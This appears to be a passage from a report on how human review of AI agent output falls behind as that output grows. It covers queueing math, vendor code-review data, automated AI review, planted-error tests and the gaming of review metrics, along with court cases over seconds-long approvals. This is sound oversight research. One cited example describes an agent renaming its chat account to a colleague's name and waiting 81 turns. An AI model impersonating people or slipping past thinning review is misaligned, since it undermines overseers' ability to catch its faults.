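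The factor of 4.6 is only an illustration. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates growth in the capacity to run AI agents. The number of actions may grow more slowly if companies leave some of that capacity idle or use more of it on each action. Use can also grow much faster in one place. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* describes recent use among OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices OpenAI charges for its models. If actions doubled every month and review hours stayed level, attention per action would fall from 14.4 seconds to 1.8 in three months.

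To see what this does to faults, suppose that 1% of actions are faulty and reviewers spend 42 seconds on each action they check, the most efficient time in the earlier model:

| | Today | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 10,000 | 46,000 | 211,600 |
| Review hours per day | 40 | 48 | 57.6 |
| Attention per action | 14.4 seconds | 3.8 seconds | 1.0 second |
| Share of actions reviewed | 34% | 9% | 2.3% |
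| Faults caught per day | 14 | 17 | 20 |
| Faults missed per day | 86 | 443 | 2,096 |

The number of faults caught grows with review hours, so when actions increase faster than those hours, the number missed grows faster than the number caught. Naito points out that institutions respond to the errors they observe. A company that tracked only the faults it caught would see a rise from 14 to 20 a day, while the number it missed grew 24-fold.

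Better agents could offset this. To keep missed faults at 86 a day after one year, the fault rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.19%.

### When work exceeds review capacity

Naito expresses the limit on review as a condition:

V × L ≤ C

Naito defines the coverage ratio as C/(VL), where C is the reviewer time available in a period, V is the number of outputs that need review, and L is the reviewer time each one needs. If all 10,000 actions needed 42 seconds of review, the company's 40 hours would cover 34% of the work.

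Dividing both sides by V gives L ≤ C/V. When reviewers use all their available time, C/V is attention per action, so the condition requires attention per action to be at least the time an average action needs. Few companies know how much time that is. Naito treats the condition as a hypothesis about institutions and has not fitted it to data.

More accurate agents may not reduce L by much. Naito divides a reviewer's work into deciding what kind of statement an output makes, judging whether it is right, and acting on the judgment. Greater accuracy mainly shortens the second step, partly because reviewers check less when errors are rare.

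When AI output grows faster than reviewers' capacity to check it, queues lengthen, reviewers spend less time on each item, or some items pass unreviewed. A company's rules affect which of these happens. If every change needs a person's approval, work piles up until reviewers speed up. If agents can proceed without approval, more of their work goes unchecked.

A queue is the safest of the three when agents must wait for approval, because a change can't do harm while it waits. When people review actions afterwards, a longer queue increases exposure to harm.

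### Why queues grow sharply near full capacity

Waiting times rise steeply well before reviewers run out of time. Suppose pull requests arrive at random, averaging v per hour, and one reviewer spends an average of L hours on each. The reviewer's utilisation, u, is the share of working time spent on reviews, so u = v × L.

Let T be the average time from a pull request's arrival to the end of its review. With v arrivals an hour, each staying for T hours, an average of v × T pull requests are waiting or under review at any moment. A new arrival has to wait for all of them and then for its own review. If each takes L hours on average,

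T = (v × T) × L + L

Replacing v × L with u and solving for T gives T = L / (1 − u). Subtracting the review itself leaves the wait:

wait = L × u / (1 − u)

For a reviewer who works eight hours a day and takes 12 minutes per pull request, this gives:

| Pull requests per day | Utilisation | Average wait, in working time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 12 minutes |
| 32 | 80% | 48 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 1.8 hours |
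| 38 | 95% | 3.8 hours |
| 39 | 97.5% | 7.8 hours |

If a reviewer can handle 40 pull requests a day, going from 36 to 39 a day adds 8% to the work but more than quadruples the wait. The reviewer can't save idle time for later, and someone who is nearly always busy has little spare time to clear a backlog. At 44 a day, the backlog grows by four every day, so the wait keeps getting longer. After 20 working days, the backlog reaches 80 pull requests, or two full days of work.

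The calculation assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Waits would be shorter at the same utilisation if several reviewers shared a queue, and longer if agents submitted work in bursts.

### How fast code output is growing

Software companies have some of the best records of output growing faster than people can review it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer had been flat from 2021 to 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, and human review had become a bottleneck.

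Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity gains. Line counts are a better measure of review work, because someone has to read the code however useful it is. An engineer who spent one hour a day on review in 2024 would need a full eight-hour day to read eight times as much code at the same speed. Engineers who stop writing code have more time to review it, but that is a one-time gain.

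Output is also growing elsewhere. According to Anthropic, GitHub's users made about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025 and were making 275 million a week by mid-2026. Epoch AI used AI models to estimate how long the merged pull requests of 41 core contributors to OpenAI's public Codex project would have taken without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 contained more than 24 hours of work, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because people without AI would have built less or built it differently.

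Companies that sell tools for measuring software teams have published figures on what happens next. Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) covers 22,000 developers in more than 4,000 teams. For each team, it compares the two quarters when AI use was lowest with the two when it was highest:

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Merged pull requests per developer | +16% |
| Average size of a pull request | +51% |
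| Median wait for a first review | +157% |
| Median time in review | +442% |
| Pull requests merged without any review | +31% |

The changes in number and size together imply that each developer merged roughly 76% more lines. Waits grew by more than 76%, as the queueing formula predicts for busy reviewers. If a reviewer at 50% utilisation received 76% more pull requests, utilisation would rise to 88% and the average wait would be about seven times as long.

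The rise in unreviewed work is relative. If 10% of pull requests went unreviewed before, a 31% rise in that share would bring it to about 13%. If Faros counted unreviewed pull requests instead of calculating their share, part of the rise reflects the larger number merged.

The changes Faros found may also have causes other than AI use, since much else could have changed at these companies over two years. Faros reported only measures with a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so measures that stayed level would be missing.

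### Reading time and waiting time

Faros takes its review times from software that tracks only the status of tasks, so these figures do not measure how long people spend reading. Reviewers could be working harder to bring poor code up to standard, as Faros suggests, but longer queues could produce the same figures.

LinearB, another company in this business, analysed 8.1 million pull requests from 4,800 teams. Pearson (2026), who works there, reports the results in *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down*. AI-generated pull requests waited more than 16 hours on average before a reviewer picked them up, compared with about 3.3 hours for those written without AI. Review then took about 194 minutes for AI-generated pull requests and 252 minutes for the others. Pearson concludes that reviewers probably scan AI-generated code instead of reading it closely.

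The definitions of these measures make that conclusion doubtful:

| Measure | Starts | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's minutes to review | Someone creates the pull request | First review |
| LinearB's time to review | The pull request is ready for review | First review |
| LinearB's review time | First comment or approval | Merge |

GitHub's *Add review cycles and time to adoption phases in the usage API* (2026) and LinearB's *Time to Review Metric* describe measures of waiting time. LinearB's *Review Time Metric* describes a third measure, which starts only when the reviewer first comments or approves. If a reviewer reads a change for 12 minutes, approves it without comment and merges it a minute later, LinearB records one minute of review time and counts the 12 minutes of reading as waiting time.

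Review time defined this way also includes time spent waiting for the author to fix problems. An agent may respond to a comment within minutes, while a human author may be in a meeting or asleep. Reviews of AI-generated code could therefore finish sooner even if reviewers read it just as carefully.

The comparison may also cover different kinds of work. LinearB calculates review time only for pull requests that people merge after a review. Within 30 days, teams merged 84.5% of pull requests written without AI but only 32.7% of AI-generated ones, so the AI-generated pull requests in the comparison may mostly be those that were easier to accept.

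Vendors' data are therefore good evidence that work waits longer and some evidence that more of it passes unreviewed. They do not establish that reviewers spend less time on each item; a company would have to measure active review time to find out.

Evidence on quality is mixed as well. Faros found that incidents, such as outages, more than tripled per merged pull request. But Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared 2,275 merged agent-written pull requests with the same number written by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as the human ones, or less likely. The two results can both be right because the studies covered different kinds of changes. Most pull requests in Faros' data came from people using AI, and agents independently opened fewer than 1%.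 Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied only changes that had passed any review they received and been merged by November 2025.

### More review on GitHub, or less

Public projects on GitHub provide evidence against a steady decline in review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, Carnegie Mellon University, 2026) draws on the full pull request histories of projects that use coding agents. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, the share without review had fallen to about 14%, close to the steady rate for human-written pull requests.

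This appears to conflict with the study by Yu, Jia and colleagues, in which reviewers approved more of agents' pull requests and commented less as they gained experience. Both findings could be true if people reviewed a larger share of pull requests but inspected each one less, though neither study measured how long reviewers spent reading.

The Carnegie Mellon results also depend on who counts as a reviewer. A developer who asks an agent for a change and then reads the result could count as a reviewer checking the agent's work or as an author checking their own. Of the agent-written pull requests, 40.1% were examined only by the developer who had run the agent, while 21.5% of the human-written ones were examined only by their author.

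Suppose that nobody reviews 14 of every 100 pull requests of either kind, and round the study's other figures:

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody examined it | 14 | 14 |
| Only the person who ran the agent or wrote the code examined it | 40 | 22 |
| Someone else examined it | 46 | 64 |
| Independent review, if running the agent makes someone the author | 46 | 64 |
| Independent review, if running the agent leaves someone independent | 86 | 64 |

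Agarwal and colleagues found that agent-written code in their data gets less independent review than human-written code under one rule and more under another. They consider both rules defensible.

For attention per action, H includes the time that the person who ran the agent spends reviewing its work. But that person may share the misunderstanding that led to a fault. For example, someone who asks for the wrong discount rule will not object when the agent implements that rule as requested. A company should therefore report other reviewers' time separately.

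### How long each response helps

A company with too little review time can add reviewers, make each review more efficient, let software do some of the work or limit what agents produce. Naito shows mathematically why the first three may only delay the problem. If work grows by a constant percentage every year and capacity grows more slowly, a one-off improvement in capacity buys a fixed amount of time. Multiplying capacity by k, or dividing the work by k, buys

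ln(k) / ln(work growth factor / capacity growth factor)

years. In the example, the growth factors are 4.6 and 1.2, and the lower part of the fraction is 1.34.

| Change | Multiplies capacity by | Time before growth cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as many reviewers | 2 | 6 months |
| Whole sessions reviewed instead of single actions | 2.8 | 9 months |
| Engineers go from one hour of review a day to eight | 8 | 19 months |
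| Software takes over 95% of review work | 20 | 27 months |

To keep attention at 14.4 seconds per action by hiring alone, the company would have to grow from five full-time reviewers to 23 after one year and 106 after two. New reviewers would also need time to learn the code.

Faros argues against relying on more reviewers for a different reason. It says the code has too many faults when it reaches review, so companies should improve it first. It recommends giving agents clearer standards and making them test their own work. Faros sells software for managing AI development, so it has an interest in this advice, but fewer faults would reduce the harm from missed ones whatever the size of the review team.

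The factor of 2.8 for reviewing whole sessions assumes that a reviewer needs one minute to learn the context and 32 seconds to check each action. Sixty actions, each from a different session, then take 92 minutes to review, and sixty from the same session take 33.

However, the larger unit should be a complete task, not just more code. In Pearson's data, a quarter of AI-assisted pull requests contain more than 400 lines, while a quarter of those written without AI contain more than 157. LinearB recommends staying below 300 lines. Combining three unrelated changes in one pull request reduces V but raises L, and doesn't reduce the reviewer's work.

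Limits on output can slow the growth in actions. If the company held that growth to 20% a year, attention per action would stop falling. Even if growth only slowed from 4.6-fold to 2.3-fold a year, doubling the number of reviewers would offset the decline for about 13 months instead of six. For example, the company could let agents open new pull requests only while fewer than ten are waiting for review.

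Submitters can easily evade a limit on the number of submissions by making each one larger. Naito gives the example of two patent applications, one with three claims and ten pages, the other with fifty claims, 120 pages and eighty references. Naito proposes estimating the review effort for each submission from features that software can count, and capping the total effort required by the submissions admitted. In simulations, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with improving review alone. The simulations used assumed ranges as inputs, and the advantage disappeared in most runs if submitters learned to get round the system and its effect wore off within about six years.

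Naito designed the cap for institutions that anyone can submit to, such as patent offices and scientific journals. In 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists share papers before peer review, limited each person to two submissions a month. A company has more control because it decides how many agents to run. But slowing its agents down reduces its output, and it may be reluctant to do that if its competitors don't.

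Open-source projects are closer to Naito's case. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people with experience of code review. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests outright, but wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would answer questions and take responsibility for the code afterwards. These demands reduce L by moving work from the reviewer back to the contributor, but may also put off newcomers. Rahman and colleagues cite research in which the merge rate for one-time contributors fell 18% below its expected level as AI-generated contributions increased.

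### Automated review as a substitute for human time

Automated review can grow with agents' output because computers produce both. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) announced a product in which several agents look for bugs in each pull request, check each other's findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. The system cannot approve a change, so a person still makes that decision.

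The share of Anthropic's pull requests that received substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using an automated code review system. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the system's findings as incorrect. In one case, it warned that a routine-looking one-line change would stop users from logging in to a service, and the engineer later said they would have missed the problem.

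The agents could have written all the additional comments, so the rise from 16% to 54% does not show that people reviewed more. Neither percentage is a detection rate, because some pull requests have no faults to comment on and a reviewer can find one fault in a change while missing another. The low share of findings marked incorrect suggests few false alarms, provided engineers mark the ones they notice, but it does not measure how many faults the system missed.

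Anthropic reports that, in a retrospective test, automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its Claude website and missed the rest. These bugs had already got past the company's existing checks, so the test estimates what automated review would add.

If automated review caught a third of the faults that reviewers miss in the running example, the number missed after one year would fall from 443 a day to about 295, which is still more than three times today's 86.

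Running automated review first can save human time if agents fix the faults before a person opens the change, but it can also add work. Anthropic's system found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 issues. An engineer who spent three minutes checking each issue would need over 22 minutes, nearly twice as long as the 12-minute review in the earlier example.

Naito objects that an AI reviewer can be wrong, so a person who approves work because the AI passed it is certifying something no person has reviewed. The objection is strongest when people stop checking altogether. If they still examine a random sample of the changes the AI reviewer passed, the company can at least estimate how often the AI reviewer misses faults.

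The ratio should exclude AI review time. In the earlier example, a 12-minute review of 60 tool calls came to 12 seconds per call. Adding 20 minutes of automated review would raise the figure to 32 seconds. If the human reviewer then stopped reading, the figure would be 20 seconds, still higher than the original 12, even though human attention had fallen to zero.

Minutes of AI review are not comparable to minutes of human review. Ten agents working in parallel can take the same 20 minutes as one, and faster computers could shorten the review without making it less thorough. A company can instead report three figures: human attention per action, the share of actions that software reviews, and the share of faults that the software catches. If human attention per action falls while the other two figures rise, the company may be catching more faults than before.

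## Testing whether review catches errors

Attention per action, sampling rates and audit intervals measure effort, so a company also needs to find out how many errors its reviews catch. It can plant known errors among the items under review, have a second person repeat some of the reviews, or trace errors discovered later back to the reviews that missed them. Planting errors gives the most direct estimate of the detection rate, and airports have done it for at least 20 years.

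### False threats in airport baggage

Baggage screeners search X-ray images for bombs, guns and knives that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a stored picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. It typically does this to 1% to 4% of bags, according to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025).

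A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the software planted it. If so, the screener examines the bag again without the false image; otherwise, staff inspect the bag. *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes a message that appears when a screener misses a planted threat. A screener's score is the share of planted threats detected, and EU rules require extra training for anyone who scores too low.

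Buser and colleagues tested whether these scores reflect an ability to find real weapons. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, along with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners as a group caught 79% of the real items, a lower share than of the planted ones. The scores therefore indicate which screeners are stronger, or whether detection is improving, more reliably than they indicate the share of real threats caught.

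One reason for the gap is that some planted threats are too easy. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images and considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Some showed a gun on top of a small purse, where no attacker would leave it.

The frequency of planted threats also affects how often people miss them. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate quadrupled when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. When targets are rare, people look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

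*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to solve this problem, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and it also increased false alarms. The failure of slower responses suggests that setting a minimum review time may not be enough to help a company catch more rare faults.

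Planted errors can change the detection rate they are meant to measure. If a company plants errors for only one month a year, its reviewers may do well that month, and the company may learn little about how well they catch errors the rest of the year.

### Silent defects in code

Dissanayake and colleagues also planted errors in an experiment with a coding agent. Each of the 36 participants used the agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct for two functions, contained a silent defect in two, and visibly failed the automatic checks in two. Participants often missed the silent defects despite feeling confident.

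In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Running the example supplied with the task would not reveal this. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made at least one check beyond the required one | 65 |
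| Checked for a problem specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. A company that counted extra checks as careful review would have recorded it in 92% of these tasks, but participants resolved the defect in only 39%. Most of this gap came from checks that could not have exposed the defect, such as asking the agent to "check" its own code. In five cases, participants saw the evidence but misread it.

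Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Their average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, from 4.17 out of 5 before the feedback to 4.09 after it.

The effect of seeing the agent fail may fade quickly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks involved six people, so this is weak evidence.

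The study used short exercises, and one participant admitted trying less hard because the stakes felt low. Detection also depended heavily on the defect. Participants resolved 8% of the silent defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, so a company could raise its detection rate just by planting easier errors.

### Choosing, inserting and removing errors

The best planted errors resemble the faults that agents really make. Testers can draw them from past incidents or from published records of failed runs, such as the 95 in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, where 71 of the original faults lay in the agent's goals, plans, evidence or memory. In one example from the paper, an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for information renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A test with only typing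 mistakes and crashes would not show whether reviewers notice this kind of fault.

To test whether reviewers would notice a wrong refund rule, the company could have someone outside the review team copy a real pull request, change the rule in the copy and put the copy in the review queue. Reviewers can approve the copy, but the review tool cannot merge it. After the reviewer decides, the tool reveals the planted error, deletes the copy and sends the original for a fresh review, because a reviewer who finds one error may stop looking for others. Airport screeners likewise look at a bag again after a test.

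To plant an error in a command that needs approval, the company can change the text on the screen without changing the command itself, as Anthropic did in its test of 1,053 people. The company should list every error it plants and confirm that it has removed each one. Reviewers should know that the company plants errors, but not when.

Similar tests can reveal problems in the review software itself. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) studied a system in which an AI agent from one company reviews the work of an agent from another. They found that the system had counted a review as complete even though the reviewing program had ended with an error. An earlier version had also reported success when the reviewer received only part of the work.

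### How many planted errors are enough

If reviewers catch a share d of n planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate is approximately

d ± 1.96 × √(d(1 − d) / n)

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors. The standard error is 4 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus 7.8 percentage points, or about 72% to 88%. Halving that margin would take 400 planted errors. If reviewers caught 70 of 100 in the next quarter, the drop could still be due to chance.

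Smaller tests give much less precise estimates. In Xu and Chen's pilot, the reviewing agent raised a substantial issue in 8 of 20 pieces of work (40%). Their 95% confidence interval, calculated with a more exact method, runs from 19.1% to 63.9%.

These intervals describe a whole team. Comparing individuals takes many more planted errors, because each person must be tested on enough of them. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups, but they recommend at least 0.8 when the result affects someone's job. In the first half-year, reaching 0.7 took 93 planted images per screener. By the eighth half-year, it took 189, and reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener saw.

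The requirement grew because hit rates rose and the screeners' scores became harder to tell apart. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more of the easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%. A company should likewise retire planted errors that reviewers have seen before.

Baggage screeners who only see threats as images planted by software may assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted image. A code reviewer might similarly relax after finding the week's planted error. Unequal rewards might help keep attention on rare faults. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, they improved people's detection of rare targets, although how often a target appeared had a stronger effect.

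The company should also record how many sound changes its reviewers reject. Someone who rejects everything catches every planted error.

### Two independent reviewers

With a second review, you can estimate how many real faults remain without having to plant any. Suppose two people separately review the same changes. Reviewer A finds 20 faults and reviewer B finds 15, including 10 that A also found.

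B found 10 of A's 20 faults, which suggests a detection rate of 50%. If B found half of all the faults, and found 15, there must be about 30:

estimated total = 20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they found 25 different faults (20 + 15 − 10), so about five of the estimated 30 remain. A's estimated detection rate is 20 out of 30, or 67%. Because the numbers are small, the estimate changes substantially with the number of faults found by both. If they had found eight faults in common, the estimated total would be 37.5 and about ten would remain. With 12 in common, the estimated total would be 25 and two would remain.

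The calculation assumes independence, meaning that B is just as likely to find a fault A missed as one A found. This assumption fails if B reads A's comments first, so the reviewers must work separately. It also fails when some faults are harder for everyone to find. Suppose there are 40 faults, and each reviewer finds 90% of the 20 easy ones and 10% of the 20 hard ones. Each finds 20 on average, with about 16.4 in common. The estimated total is then only 24.4, which leaves out most of the hard faults.

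Shared blind spots make the estimate too low in the same way. If neither reviewer can see the customer data that would expose a certain kind of fault, neither will find it, and the estimate stays the same whether there are five such faults or 500. Two copies of the same AI model are especially likely to share blind spots. If instead one reviewer looks only for security problems and the other only for slow code, they will find few faults in common and the estimate will be too high.

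Second reviews are expensive, but they catch errors. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people examine each scan. A company could give a random tenth of its reviewed items to a second reviewer and use planted errors to test for blind spots that both reviewers might share.

### Defects that escape review

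Some missed faults eventually reveal themselves, for example through a customer's complaint or an outage. Chan and colleagues propose that AI companies track defects in randomly chosen samples of AI-generated work, such as pull requests and analyses of experiments. For each piece of work, a company would record:

- whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was, and how much AI helped
- what defects it had and how severe they were
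- whether each defect came to light during review, after review but before release, or after release

The company would then report the share of work with defects and the time it took to find them. Chan and colleagues expect this metric to take the most effort of those they recommend to companies for tracking oversight. People may disagree about what counts as a defect, especially in research, and "human review" may range from a quick glance at one company to a detailed audit at another.

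Comparing levels of review can also be misleading, because companies send riskier work to closer review. Suppose that close review catches 80% of faults and quick review catches 20%:

| | Close review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes reviewed | 1,000 risky ones | 1,000 routine ones |
| Faulty changes | 200 | 20 |
| Caught in review | 160 | 4 |
| Escaped | 40 | 16 |
| Escaped defects per 100 changes | 4.0 | 1.6 |

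Close review catches four times the share of faults that lighter review does, but more than twice as many faults get past it. A manager who looked only at the last row might conclude that close review does harm. For a fair comparison, the company could randomly assign closer review to some of a group of changes that are similar in risk and easy to undo.

Detection rates also overstate how well reviewers perform, because many escaped defects are never found. If only 10 of the 40 escapes from close review surface, the company will calculate a detection rate of 160 out of 170, or 94%, instead of the true 80%. The rate will be most overstated for recent work, since its defects have had the least time to appear.

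### How people can game the figures

Once a company rewards people for a figure, they have a reason to improve the figure instead of the review. Every measure of effort has an easy way to do this. The examples below use the company with 10,000 agent actions and 40 hours of review a day:

| Figure | How to improve it without better review | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | Five reviewers each leave a change open on screen for an extra half hour a day | Attention per action rises from 14.4 to 15.3 seconds |
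| Sampling rate | Reviewers open 1,000 harmless file searches for two seconds each | The rate rises by 10 percentage points for 33 minutes' work |
| Number of actions | Agents bundle every ten actions into one script | Attention per action rises from 14.4 to 144 seconds |
| Audit interval | Auditors check one action a day instead of 299 a week | The interval falls from seven days to one, but a fault in 1% of actions lasts about 100 days instead of four |

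Recorded review time can include time when a window is open but no one is reading. Checking whether longer review times come with a higher detection rate is a better safeguard than a short idle cut-off, which also discards time that careful reviewers spend reading. When a script bundles several commands, the company can count each command. To avoid samples made up of easy items, it can have software choose items at random within each level of risk.

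Detection rates also need safeguards, because whoever runs the test can make it easier. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US government's auditors, describes covert tests by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the agency responsible for screening at US airports. TSA staff had run the tests at their own airports. When a contractor ran the same kind of test at 40 of those airports, screeners did worse.

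TSA officials suspected that local staff had trouble keeping the tests secret. One small airport struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise. This raised scores, though not necessarily through cheating. The gap narrowed after TSA discussed the results with airport security directors and kept the contractor on for further tests.

Missing results are another weakness. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports reported no results from threat image projection to TSA's national database. TSA blamed new X-ray machines with the software switched off and older ones that could not send results automatically. It also had no process for checking which airports had reported. After GAO recommended enforcing the reporting requirement, TSA issued new procedures in October 2016.

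A company can avoid similar problems by having people outside the review team choose the planted errors and keep the results. It should publish the number of errors planted as well as the share caught, so that a team cannot hide the ones it missed.

### A one-page report

The example company could report review effort and results together on one page each quarter. High-severity actions are irreversible, medium-severity actions are reversible changes to live systems or customer data, and low-severity actions are everything else. The figures are invented, but the daily review time still adds up to 40 hours.

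| | High severity | Medium severity | Low severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per day | 80 | 1,920 | 8,000 |
| Sampling rate | 100% | 25% | 4% |
| Review time: fastest tenth below | 3 minutes | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Review time: median | 9 minutes | 90 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Review time: slowest tenth above | 19 minutes | 270 seconds | 320 seconds |
| Attention per action | 10 minutes | 30 seconds | 4.8 seconds |
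| Planted errors caught | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 20 of 50 |
| Detection rate (95% interval) | 80% (72–88%) | 60% (50–70%) | 40% (26–54%) |
| Share of all faults caught | 80% | 15% | 1.6% |
| Audit interval | Reviewed before they run | 1 day | 5 working days |
| Expected exposure | 125 actions | 1,100 actions | 20,000 actions |
| Escaped defects found so far | 3 | 21 | 9 |

The share of all faults caught is the sampling rate multiplied by the detection rate. The exposure estimates count only actions of the same severity. They assume that a fault spoils 1% of those actions and that audits sample the latest day's work. As the company finds real faults, it should replace these estimates with the exposure of those faults.

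If 1% of actions are faulty at every level, reviewers catch about 5% of all faults but 80% of the most severe ones. Neither an overall detection rate nor the overall attention of 14.4 seconds per action would show this difference.

Review of low-severity actions needs the most improvement. At least a tenth of these reviews last less than five seconds, which is probably too little time to understand the action. The company also audits 1,600 of these actions once a week. Checking 320 every working day would take the same number of hours and cut the expected exposure from 20,000 actions to about 7,100.

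The low count of nine escaped defects in that column is not reassuring either. With 1% of actions faulty, the detection rates imply that reviewers passed about 125 faulty actions at medium severity and another 125 at low severity over the quarter's 65 working days. The company has found 21 of the medium-severity ones and nine of the low-severity ones, perhaps because fewer people notice when a low-severity action goes wrong.

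## Review time in law and regulation

The example company chose the figures for its own quarterly report. A court or regulator that judged oversight by review time would also have to decide how much time is enough. US judges have twice treated a few seconds as too little to count as review, but did not set a minimum either time.

### Four seconds to approve a lawsuit

In 2011, the law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock in New Jersey over a credit card debt of about $8,100. Software and non-lawyer staff prepared the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, and a lawyer, Ralph Gulko, approved it on screen. Bock then sued the firm, arguing that a complaint signed by a lawyer misleads the debtor, and so breaks US debt-collection law, if no lawyer has meaningfully reviewed it.

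Computer records showed that Gulko had Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day and approved 663. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* (2014), the federal judge, Kevin McNulty, ruled against the firm. He found nothing wrong with automating the preparation and accepted that reasonable people could disagree about what a proper review involves. But he wrote that "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it". Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2015) reported that two US regulators took the same view in a brief on the case. The court ruled for Bock again in 2017, according to insideARM's *Bock v. Pressler Returns; Court Rules Again for Plaintiff*.

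The records were strong evidence because nobody can read a file for longer than it is open. At four words a second, Gulko could have read about 16 words.

Four seconds may have been enough for the check the firm wanted from Gulko. One of his screens showed the complaint, and the other showed basic facts about the debt and any warnings from earlier checks. If he saw no warning and the facts matched, he typed "GD", for "good". But the law required a lawyer's judgment about the case, and nobody at the firm had seen Bock's contract with the bank or the agreement that transferred his debt. Gulko could not have learned what those documents contained by spending more time on the same two screens.

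### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per denial

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment through a system called PxDx, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx compares the code for a test or treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna will pay. When the code doesn't match the list, a company doctor signs the denial. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials at a time in about ten seconds.

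At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. If a careful review takes at least 30 seconds, the doctors could have carefully reviewed at most 12,000 of the claims, or 4%.

Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple software for matching codes, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm, and that it doesn't deny anyone care because patients have already had the treatment. In a longer account, Cigna adds that the system covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Doctors' offices can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. Cigna also maintains that its medical directors review the claims where the codes don't match.

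The 94% payment rate has little bearing on the complaint about denials. Under California law, only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may refuse a request as not medically necessary. Paying a claim doesn't require that judgment. If the 300,000 denials were 6% of the claims PxDx checked, it checked about five million. Spread over all of them, the doctors' time falls from 1.2 seconds per denial to 0.07 seconds per claim, but a court learns nothing more about how carefully anyone reviewed the denials.

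Six patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 the US District Court for the Eastern District of California allowed part of the case to continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that a director's sign-off was enough, but the court held that the plans did not allow the company to leave the decision to an algorithm and have a medical director merely approve the result. On the California law, the court reasoned that doctors who average 1.2 seconds per request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

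At that stage the court had to assume that the patients' factual allegations were true. In the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and argues that the figure would not support the patients' case anyway. The court also found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients, who therefore could not challenge its use.

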